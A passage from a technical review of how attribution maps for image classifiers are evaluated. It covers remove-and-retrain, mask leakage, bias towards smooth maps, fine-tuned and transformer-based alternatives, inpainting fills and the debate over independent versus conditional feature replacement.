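| Sobel edge filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

After retraining, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation almost always did worse than the random ranking, though Guided Backpropagation did slightly better with 10% of the input removed. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did no better. Without retraining, the first three methods had seemed to work.

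Two related methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not say why these two worked well. Squaring makes large negative values count as important, but squaring without averaging raised the three basic methods only slightly above random. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

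### Which model does ROAR test?

An attribution map describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network didn't use those pixels or the same information appears elsewhere in the image.

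Repeated information is a serious problem for ROAR. Suppose a bird's head and its wings each identify the species, and the classifier uses only the head. A faithful map ranks the head first. ROAR removes the head from every image, the new network learns to use the wings, and accuracy hardly falls, just as it would if the map had ranked the sky first. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing pixels in several steps and looking for a sudden drop when the last copy of the evidence is removed. That would reveal the redundancy, but a map that ranked the wings first and the head second would produce the same drop at the same point, so the test still wouldn't show which map describes the classifier.

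A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because the removed pixels may have held information about the class that the original network never used. Brocki and Chung (2023) argue in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* that ROAR measures the loss of information a new network could learn from, which generally differs from the loss of information the original network relies on. They suspect that this difference explains the poor results of the common methods. When they tested gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients without retraining a network for each map, all three beat a random ranking.

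ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, timed the evaluation of one attribution method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. It took 3,903 seconds with retraining and 18 seconds without. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though they note that researchers have applied it at small scale because of the computation it requires. It is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which ran it on CIFAR-10 as a more rigorous supplement to the standard tests.

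Retraining also doesn't settle which replacement value to use. Most attribution methods score a feature relative to some reference value. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns that a test can be biased if it replaces removed features with a different value. The linear example in the previous section had the same problem, even though none of its inputs were unnatural.

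### The shape of the mask can give away the class

Rong and colleagues found a less obvious flaw, which is that the area ROAR paints over can itself reveal the answer. If a classifier has to identify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a sensible map marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The object is gone when the new network is trained, but the painted patch's position still identifies the correct side. Accuracy therefore doesn't fall, and ROAR gives a sensible map a terrible score.

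They made the argument exact with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side, I(C; x′), is how much the altered image reveals about the class, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is how much the surviving pixel values reveal to someone who already knows the mask, which is what ROAR should measure. I(C; M) is how much the mask reveals by itself. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is how much the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. When a single fixed colour fills every gap, anyone can read the mask off the image, so this last term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the class information leaked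 by the mask.

The leak was large. A ResNet-18 that received only masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, with no image content, classified CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. When ROAR removed the half of the pixels that the same method ranked highest, retrained networks still reached 74.95%. Rong and colleagues then filled the gaps by blending the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask hard to see, and accuracy dropped to 67.52%. The difference is only a rough measure of the leak, because the two fills also preserve different amounts of the picture.

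A leak raises accuracy, so it counts against a map when the test removes the highest-ranked pixels and in its favour when the test keeps them. If a useless map led the test to blank out the upper part of the image for one class and the lower part for another, it would get a perfect score in the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels. With the fixed fill, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods in one removal order and first in the other. Across all eight methods that Rong and colleagues tried, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with the fixed fill and 0.61 with the blended fill.

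They think the leak may cause much of this inconsistency. The leak can't explain all of it, because the correlation was just as low (0.01) without retraining, and a network that has never trained on masked images can't have learned which mask goes with which class. Unnatural inputs are a more likely cause in that case.

The leak also gives random rankings an advantage in ROAR. A random mask contains no information about the class, whereas a mask computed from a classifier usually contains some. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the result as a spurious correlation between mask and label, which the retrained network uses. Losing to a random ranking is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appears.

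### A bias towards blurry maps

The newest criticism concerns the shape of the removed regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on the bird photographs of CUB-200 with two rankings that used no information about the network. One removed single pixels at random, and the other removed one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of the image removed, retrained accuracy was 70.99% for the scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%.

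A retrained network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. A random rectangle would therefore look like an excellent explanation next to ROAR's usual control, which removes individual pixels at random. This is the reverse of the bias that Wang and Wang found without retraining, where scattered holes did the most damage. Retraining seems to replace a bias towards speckled maps with a bias towards smooth ones. That bias also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects.

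Song and colleagues then smoothed existing attribution maps, either with a Gaussian blur or by giving each pixel the highest value in its neighbourhood. They tested each kind of smoothing in 81 comparisons, covering three image datasets, nine types of map and three fractions of pixels removed. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. The results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

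ROAD, the test that Rong and colleagues built around their blended fill, showed the same bias, with improvements in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons. Hiding the mask therefore doesn't remove the preference for smooth maps. Many of the individual differences were small, but their direction was very consistent.

Their theoretical argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't add information to it. The smoothing step sees only the map, never the image or the network. Let X be the image, A the map, k(A) the smoothed map, and Z the network together with the choice of attribution method. Then

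I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, smoothing the attribution map can't add information about the network, so any improvement in its ROAR score must have another cause.

A map can get the best possible ROAR score without containing any information about the model. In a two-pixel example, each pixel is a coin flip and the label always equals pixel 1. The original map marks whichever pixel the model relies on. If that is pixel 2, ROAR removes pixel 2, and a new model predicts the label from pixel 1 without error. If the map is then processed so that it always ranks pixel 1 first, whatever the model does, ROAR removes the only source of the label and accuracy falls to chance, which is the best possible score.

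The example is sound, but the inequality shows only that blurring can't add information to a map, which could still become more accurate. Averaging several readings from a noisy thermometer adds no information either, yet the average is a better estimate of the temperature than a single reading. Gradient maps are noisy, so blurring could bring their ranking closer to the true one, and some of the improvement may be deserved. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it has no signal to clean up.

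Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, alongside its ROAR score. In their data, a linear fit to total variation explained 82 to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy across methods. Comparing each map with random masks of similar smoothness would be a more direct check.

### Training once on random masks

Masking random pixels during training also prepares a network for missing pixels, and takes less compute. Random masks don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from their shape. They don't depend on an attribution method either, so the same trained network can be used to compare every method.

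Brocki and Chung set pixels to zero in about half of the training batches. For ImageNet and Food101, they masked each pixel with a probability drawn between 0 and 0.3, and occasionally also masked squares up to 10 pixels wide. They then computed and tested all the attribution maps on the resulting network. This training lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101.

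They scored each map much as the symmetric relevance gain does, but with logits instead of probabilities. Training with masks changed which maps scored best. On Food101 with the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients scored 11.6 when it kept its positive and negative values and 22.6 when it used absolute values. With the network trained on masked images, the signed version scored 67.7 and the absolute version 29.4.

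Brocki and Chung's explanation is persuasive. A negative value marks a pixel as evidence against the predicted class, so removing that pixel should raise the class's logit. The logit did rise on the network trained with masks, but on the ordinary network it fell at once, presumably because the damage from masking outweighed the gain from removing that evidence. However, the scores come from two different networks, so some of the change could reflect what each had learned. Brocki and Chung also note that the training protects only against random gaps, whereas the gaps in a test follow an attribution map.

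Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt the idea to a classifier that already exists. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the classifier and continue training the copy on images with up to 10% of the pixels masked at random.
2. Take the s highest-ranked pixels in a test image.
3. Remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole image.
4. Record how far the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over 50 random draws.

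In an image with n pixels, the share of the top s that the test removes is therefore

min(0.5, 0.1 × n/s)

A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102 pixels. The test therefore removes half of the top pixels if s is 205, but only a fifth if s is 512. A companion measure removes low-ranked pixels in the same way, and a small fall is good for that measure.

The limit keeps the number of missing pixels within the range used to train the copy, but their arrangement can still differ from what it was trained on. Training spreads the missing pixels over the whole picture, while the test concentrates them in the region that the map marks. With a compact map and a small s, the test removes half of the pixels in one small area.

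F-Fidelity's speed advantage over ROAR grows with the number of attribution methods compared. For two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Most of F-Fidelity's time went on a single round of fine-tuning, which is not repeated for each further method.

### Can F-Fidelity recognise a worse map?

Nobody knows the true ranking of real attribution methods, so Zheng and colleagues created a set of maps with a presumed ranking. They took maps from an established method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, from 0% to 100%, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. A sound test should rank the six versions by their amount of noise. The table gives the rank correlations for removing the top pixels, where −1 is the correct order and +1 is the reverse. "Partial removal" is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the top pixels, but without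 the fine-tuning or the 10% limit.

| Images and maps | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the only test that gets the direction right in all four rows, although −0.60 is far from perfect. But in three of them, partial removal does equally well without fine-tuning. Most of the gain in those three rows comes from removing fewer pixels at random, and fine-tuning clearly helps only with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

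ROAR ranked the noisier Grad-CAM maps higher on both collections, the opposite of what a bias towards smooth maps would predict. Leakage is one possible reason, because the shape of a clean Grad-CAM mask may reveal the class, and noise would scramble that shape. Zheng and colleagues mention leakage as a weakness of ROAR but did not test whether it caused this result.

A good measure must pass the noise test, but one that passes may still score the worse of two clean maps higher, because real attribution methods differ in systematic ways, such as whether they mark edges or whole objects.

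### Does the fine-tuned copy stand for the original?

F-Fidelity scores the original classifier's attribution maps on a fine-tuned copy, so the copy has to use the same evidence as the original. Zheng and colleagues offer three checks of this. Fine-tuning barely changed a ResNet's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images (73.23% before, 73.10% after), though with 10% of the pixels masked, the original's accuracy fell to 41.81% while the copy's stayed at 72.97%. The two networks also usually made the same predictions on intact images. On Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM maps of the original and the copy looked alike.

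None of these checks is decisive. Two networks can be equally accurate, and even give the same answers, for different reasons. Comparing heatmaps by eye is informal, and Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to show small changes. It would be more convincing to compare the two networks' maps numerically, image by image and with several attribution methods. The results also vary between models. A vision transformer's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images fell from 50.25% to 46.91%.

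Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original, so they chose 10% as a compromise. Some disagreement is unavoidable because fine-tuning is meant to change how the network responds to images with gaps.

Brocki and Chung avoid the problem by training a network on masked inputs, then explaining and testing that same network. A developer can do this before release, though the model loses a point or two of accuracy. An auditor who has to explain a finished model can't, because retraining would produce a different model from the one under audit.

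## Can pixels be removed more naturally?

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still change how the test removes pixels. Picard and colleagues say that a replacement should remove the information in the pixels it covers and leave an image that is still normal for the model. As described earlier, the standard replacements they measured did better on one requirement but worse on the other.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give an example of why altered images should look natural. A classifier recognised a freight car with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, but greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the background matters more than the car.

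The two demands conflict because a fill that agrees with the pixels around it looks normal but also repeats some of what they show. Random noise avoids this repetition but doesn't look like a photograph. The 11 replacements that Picard and colleagues measured did not include blur, interpolation or generated content, so their measurements don't show whether these do better.

### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes. These often still give the classifier evidence of the original class. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs, the classifier gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. An insertion test that starts from such images therefore has about a third of the maximum score before it restores any pixels.

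*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that fully blurred photographs were still roughly recognisable by eye. In its tests, blurred patches misled a ResNet less than flat-colour patches did, but they still misled it.

Blur also removes some kinds of evidence more than others. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) point out in *GANMEX* that attribution maps computed with a blurred reference image are biased towards fine detail. A deletion test that uses blur should have the same bias. If a model recognises lemons by their colour, blurring the lemon will hardly lower the score, even though the model relies on the lemon.

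### Filling gaps from the surrounding pixels

The blended fill in ROAD, the test by Rong and colleagues, treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on the four direct neighbours as on the four diagonal ones:

x(i, j) = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

This is a reasonable assumption for photographs. In CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with its direct neighbours and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours.

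If a missing pixel's neighbour is also missing, the neighbour's value is another unknown, so a hole of 500 pixels gives 500 linear equations to solve together. For example, suppose a single row of pixels is 0.2, p, q, 0.8, where p and q are missing and each is set to the average of the pixels on either side. Then p = (0.2 + q)/2 and q = (p + 0.8)/2, which gives p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, so the values rise evenly across the gap. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels from their exact averages.

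Rong and colleagues compared this fill with the mean colour and with a generative adversarial network (GAN) they had trained to fill in missing pixels. The two accuracy columns below show accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after removing the half of the pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The two agreement columns show the rank correlation, across eight attribution methods, between the results of removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first, without retraining.

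| Fill | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, retrained network | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 14.67 | 74.95 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Blend of neighbours | 45.63 | 67.52 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 66.55 | 70.72 | −0.07 | −0.44 |

The gap between the original and retrained networks roughly measures how unusual the altered images are for the original network. It is 60 points for the mean colour, 22 for the blend and 4 for the GAN. The blend is therefore a large improvement on the mean colour, but its images are still not close to normal.

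The blend also made retraining matter less to the ranking of attribution methods. On CIFAR-10, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the mean colour was used instead. On Food-101, the correlation was 0.81 in both orders. These high correlations are the argument for skipping retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from over an hour with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

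The claim that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is less well supported. Agreement rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on the larger photographs of Food-101. Rong and colleagues note that the Food-101 curves lie close together, so small differences can change how the methods rank. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. That is a fair point, but it also makes the rise on CIFAR-10 weaker evidence that the test is accurate.

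The blend's main weakness is that the amount of information it removes depends on the shape of the gap. It restores an isolated missing pixel almost exactly, so deleting scattered pixels removes very little, while a large hole loses all its detail. This probably contributes to the bias toward smooth maps that Song and colleagues found in ROAD.

Some researchers now report ROAD alongside a test that replaces removed pixels with a flat colour. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compares ROAD with a mean-colour test for ten attribution methods on a vision transformer. The same two methods lead both tests, but Integrated Gradients rises from eighth place with the mean colour to fourth with ROAD, and LeGrad, a method for transformers, falls from fourth to eighth. The difference in fill may not be the only cause, because the ROAD score comes from images that keep just the top 10% of pixels, while the other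 score averages over many stages of removal.

### Generating a realistic fill

An inpainting model fills a gap in a picture with realistic content. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, gave this idea a precise meaning. If x_rest is the visible part of the image and z is possible content for the gap, the score without the missing region is the classifier's average output over everything the gap might plausibly contain:

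score without the region = E[f(x_rest, z)], with z drawn from p(z | x_rest)

The true distribution p(z | x_rest) is unknown, so tests approximate it with a generative model. A test that generates only one fill per gap uses a single sample instead of the average over possible fills.

Chang and colleagues used inpainting mainly to compute attribution maps, but they also built a deletion test from it. They removed pixels from 1,533 ImageNet photographs in order of importance, inpainted the gaps, and counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the classifier's score by a given percentage. The maps computed with the same inpainting model required the fewest removals. They concede that using the same model for the maps and the test may have helped these maps. However, maps computed with two simpler fills that also use the surrounding pixels still beat those computed with blur or noise.

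Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well inpainting removes an object. They erased the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and gave the results to a classifier that had correctly identified 92.3% of the originals. It still named the correct bird in 26.4% of the photographs after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with noise. Blurred photographs were therefore about three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, and greyed-out photographs 1.5 times, although Agarwal and Nguyen's summary gives a factor of three for both.

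Noise removes the most by this measure, but it may also confuse the classifier about the rest of the picture, and accuracy alone can't separate the two effects. Inpainting has a clearer advantage because it leaves no bird-shaped outline, while the other three fills leave one that the classifier can still use as evidence.

Inpainting works much less well for insertion than for deletion. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and inpainted the background, the inpainting model added feathers and beaks to the scenery, because it had learned to fill holes in a scene, not to invent one around an object. An insertion test starts with only a few pixels of the image, so the model has to invent most of the scene in all the early steps. Deletion has the same problem near its end. In Rong and colleagues' experiment with GAN fills, the gap between the original and the retrained network grew from 4 points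 with half of the pixels removed to 34 points with 90% removed.

A more basic problem is that even a perfect inpainting model can restore the evidence that the test removes. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The inpainting model then fills the gap to match the rest of the winter scene, which means painting more snow. The classifier's score doesn't fall, and the faithful map gets no credit. If the test removes the dog instead, the inpainting model paints snow there too, which adds to the evidence for a husky.

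Suppose the classifier's score is the share of the picture that is snow, and that snow covers 60% and the dog 40%. Replacing half of the snow with black pixels lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3, but inpainting over it leaves the score at 0.6. Replacing the dog with black pixels leaves the score at 0.6, while inpainting over it raises the score to 1. The test with black pixels therefore correctly shows that the classifier relies on the snow, whereas with inpainting neither removal lowers the score.

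This happens because the formula of Chang and colleagues measures what a region adds to what the rest of the image already implies, and one patch of snow adds almost nothing to the snow around it. This is a legitimate quantity, but it differs from how much the classifier uses the patch. Retraining has a similar problem, since a new network can also recover the missing evidence from elsewhere in the image.

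Better generative models make this problem worse because they recover more of what is missing. Picard and colleagues show one photograph with two different masks, one random and one structured. A diffusion model, a newer and more powerful image generator, reconstructed nearly the same picture from both, so the two corresponding attribution maps would get similar deletion scores. This is only one example, but Rong and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Their GAN produced the images closest to normal, but using it gave the least agreement between removal orders.

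Inpainting also makes the score depend on a second model. Shih and colleagues argue that attribution maps computed with a pre-trained generative model reflect that model more than the classifier, and the same could be true of test scores. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) objects that generated fills constrain the result too strongly and instead proposes knockoffs, synthetic features that imitate the statistical relations among the real ones.

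In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) add that an inpainted image can look plausible to people and still be out-of-distribution. When they compute attribution maps, they multiply the classifier's output by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how typical the altered image is. This sensibly gives strange images less influence on the map. Applied directly to a deletion curve, however, the same weighting would lower the scores of strange images and so favour the maps that produce them fastest.

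### Dropping patches inside a transformer

With a vision transformer, the test can remove part of an image without filling it with a replacement value. The model cuts the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The layers that follow accept any number of tokens, so the test can remove a patch by deleting its token before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their positions.

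Attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. If s(i, j) is the network's score for how relevant token j is to token i, the weight of j is

exp(s(i, j)) / (sum of exp(s(i, m)) over all the tokens m that remain)

A dropped token is missing from this sum. If three tokens had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the test drops the first, the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. A black patch would stay in the sum, and its black pixels would still affect the average. Attention masking has the same effect as dropping, because it sets the weight of a removed token to zero.

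Jain and colleagues compared this with blacking out patches for a ResNet-50 of similar size, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They call the resulting errors missingness bias, because the model responds to the gaps rather than the rest of the image. With parts of a flatworm blacked out, the ResNet classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. The transformer classified it as "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

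They measured the bias in three ways:

- **Spread of predictions.** With half of the patches removed at random, the ResNet's answers piled up in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's answers stayed evenly spread over the classes.
- **Changed predictions.** The ResNet soon changed its answer even when the least salient patches went first. The transformer usually kept its answer after losing large parts of the image.
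- **Relevance of the new answer.** By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new answers mostly had nothing to do with the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database of words organised by meaning. The transformer's new answers were still related to it.

They then ran a form of deletion test on four maps for each network: the network's own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other architecture, and a random map. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, its own map did best, the retrained network's map came second, and the ResNet's map and the random map had little effect. LIME and the test removed patches in the same way, which could favour a network's own map, but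 the same was true for the ResNet, where the network's own map had no advantage.

This is strong evidence that missingness bias can ruin a deletion test, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from dropping the patches. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both models, the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Dropping the patches reduced the transformer's bias further.

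An image with dropped patches is also an unusual input in one sense, because a standard vision transformer always receives every patch in training. Jain and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a second transformer with half of its patches missing, and it behaved much like the original. The same training changed the ResNet a great deal and made its deletion test work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias at all. Jain and colleagues claim more cautiously that it substantially reduces the bias, which fits the evidence better. Their claim also fits the breast MRI results, where attention masking separated the attribution methods from a random order far better than black patches did.

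Convolutional networks can't use this solution because they slide filters across the image and need a value at every position. Transformers that merge neighbouring patches similarly need a complete grid. Even where dropping works, it removes whole patches, so it can't test the fine detail of a pixel-level map. If a region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire patch. A token is also either present or absent, which rules out methods that fade parts of an image gradually.

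### An image optimised to contain nothing

Picard and colleagues propose a replacement that works for convolutional networks too. They conclude from the husky example that the replacement should not depend on the photograph, and argue that it should depend on the model, since an image that looks blank to a person may still activate the network. So they search for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's penultimate layer, just before the class scores.

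The search uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase, which is the wave's position. Picard and colleagues fix the magnitudes r at the average for the image dataset, which keeps the result statistically similar to a photograph, and adjust only the phases φ. If h(x) is the list of activations in the penultimate layer and F⁻¹ is the operation that turns waves back into an image, then they look for

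φ* = the φ that minimises ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

and the replacement image is F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ*)). The class scores are W·h(x) + v, where W is a table of weights and v a list of fixed offsets. When h(x) is zero, only v remains, so the image adds nothing for or against any class.

In their measurements, this image removed information more efficiently than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data. Part of the improvement is built in, because they measure information removal by how far the class scores fall, and the search minimises the activations that produce those scores. Their argument about distance is also incomplete. The distance from an image with zero activations to its nearest training image equals the size of the smallest activation list in the training set, which need not be small.

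More seriously, zero activation may not mean that no information is present. A feature can be inactive because nothing triggers it or because something suppresses it. Take a feature with activation max(0, e − s), where e is the evidence for the feature in the image and s is the strength of any pattern that suppresses it. The activation is zero for a blank image, where e = 0 and s = 0, but also for an image full of suppressing patterns, so the search can't distinguish the two. The difference appears when the test pastes part of the replacement into a photograph. If the rest of the photograph has e = 3, a blank patch leaves the activation at 3, but a patch with s = 2 lowers it to 1. The test would count this drop as lost evidence even though the evidence is still visible.

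The search evaluates only the complete replacement image, whereas nearly every step of a deletion test uses a mixture of the replacement and the photograph. The meaning of zero also varies between models. In a ResNet, the penultimate activations are never negative, so zero means that no feature is active. In a typical vision transformer, they can be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off also doesn't by itself show that the test ranks attribution methods more accurately.

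### Changing the image only slightly

Another way to keep the image close to normal is to change pixels slightly instead of removing them. Nieradzik and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the pixel changes in insertion and deletion tests with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to alter a model's output as much as possible.

What such a test rewards follows from a short calculation. Let g(i) be the gradient for pixel i. If the test may change each pixel in a set S by at most a small amount ε, the largest possible fall in the score is approximately

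ε × (sum of |g(i)| over the pixels in S)

The best map therefore ranks pixels by the size of their gradients. If the test adds small, zero-mean random noise, increases and decreases in the score roughly cancel, so the test has to measure how much the score varies. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, the score's variance is approximately σ² times the sum of the squared gradients, g(i)², so the best ranking is the same.

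Both versions measure how sensitive the model is to a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributes. In the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ from earlier, feature 1 always ranks first in a sensitivity test, even if its value is zero and so adds nothing to the score. Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If either of two wheels is enough for the model to assign "car" a probability near 1, a small change to one wheel has almost no effect, so both look unimportant. *What Pixels Are Enough?* likewise distinguishes pixels the output is sensitive to from pixels that are sufficient to preserve it.

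A small change isn't necessarily natural, either. Adversarial perturbations work by finding directions in which the network is unreliable. Chang and colleagues point out that an ImageNet classifier's confidence in one class falls if its confidence in any of the other 999 rises, so there are many ways to lower it without removing any evidence for that class. A test that calculates its perturbations from gradients also uses the same information as gradient-based attribution methods, so it may favour them, just as a test favours pixel-removal methods that use the same replacement value.

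## Is testing on unnatural inputs wrong in principle?

The repairs described so far all try to make the altered images more natural. Some researchers think this is a mistake. A trained model is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that could not occur naturally. Finding out which features it uses requires changing one feature and keeping the others fixed. Features tend to vary together in natural inputs, so changing only one usually creates an unnatural combination.

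Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this case in terms of causes. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into a program. A rise in income raises a person's taxes, but typing a new number into the income field of a loan program doesn't change the other inputs. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real properties are related.

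They conclude that a test should use independent replacement, which draws the values of dropped features from their usual range, regardless of the features that remain. Conditional replacement instead draws only values that are plausible given the remaining features, as an inpainting model tries to do.

### Two features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output depends only on feature 1. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in real data the two are always equal. The table shows the model's average output for the input (1, 1) when a test keeps some features and replaces the rest, followed by the resulting Shapley values.

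| | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Keep both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

A Shapley value here averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Under conditional replacement, feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first, because it reveals feature 1. It adds nothing when it comes second. So it gets half the credit, although the model never uses it.

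This difference also affects deletion tests. With independent replacement, the map that ranks feature 1 first has an AUC of 0.625 and the map that ranks feature 2 first has 0.875, so the correct map gets the better (lower) score. With conditional replacement, both maps score 0.875, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

When independent replacement drops one feature, half of the inputs it creates are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which never occur in real data. But these are also the only inputs on which this model differs from the model f = x₂, so a test that used only natural inputs could never show which feature the model reads. This is a strong argument for allowing unnatural inputs.

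Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue instead that conditional replacement is the only kind consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the example, anyone who knows that feature 2 is 1 can be certain that the output is 1, yet independent replacement gives an average of 0.5. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much a feature reveals about the output, but it has less force if the aim is to find out how the model computes that output.

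Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add little to the argument. In one, they repeatedly picked four features from smartphone sensor records, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared each kind of Shapley value with the features' true contributions. Independent replacement came closer, but they had defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent replacement computes for a linear model.

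Their defence also does not fully justify the standard tests. It supports using unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a patch from one photograph pasted into another, but gives no particular reason to paste in a black patch.

### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither kind of replacement is right in general. They fitted a linear model to health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional replacement still gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model did use. This would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left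 out.

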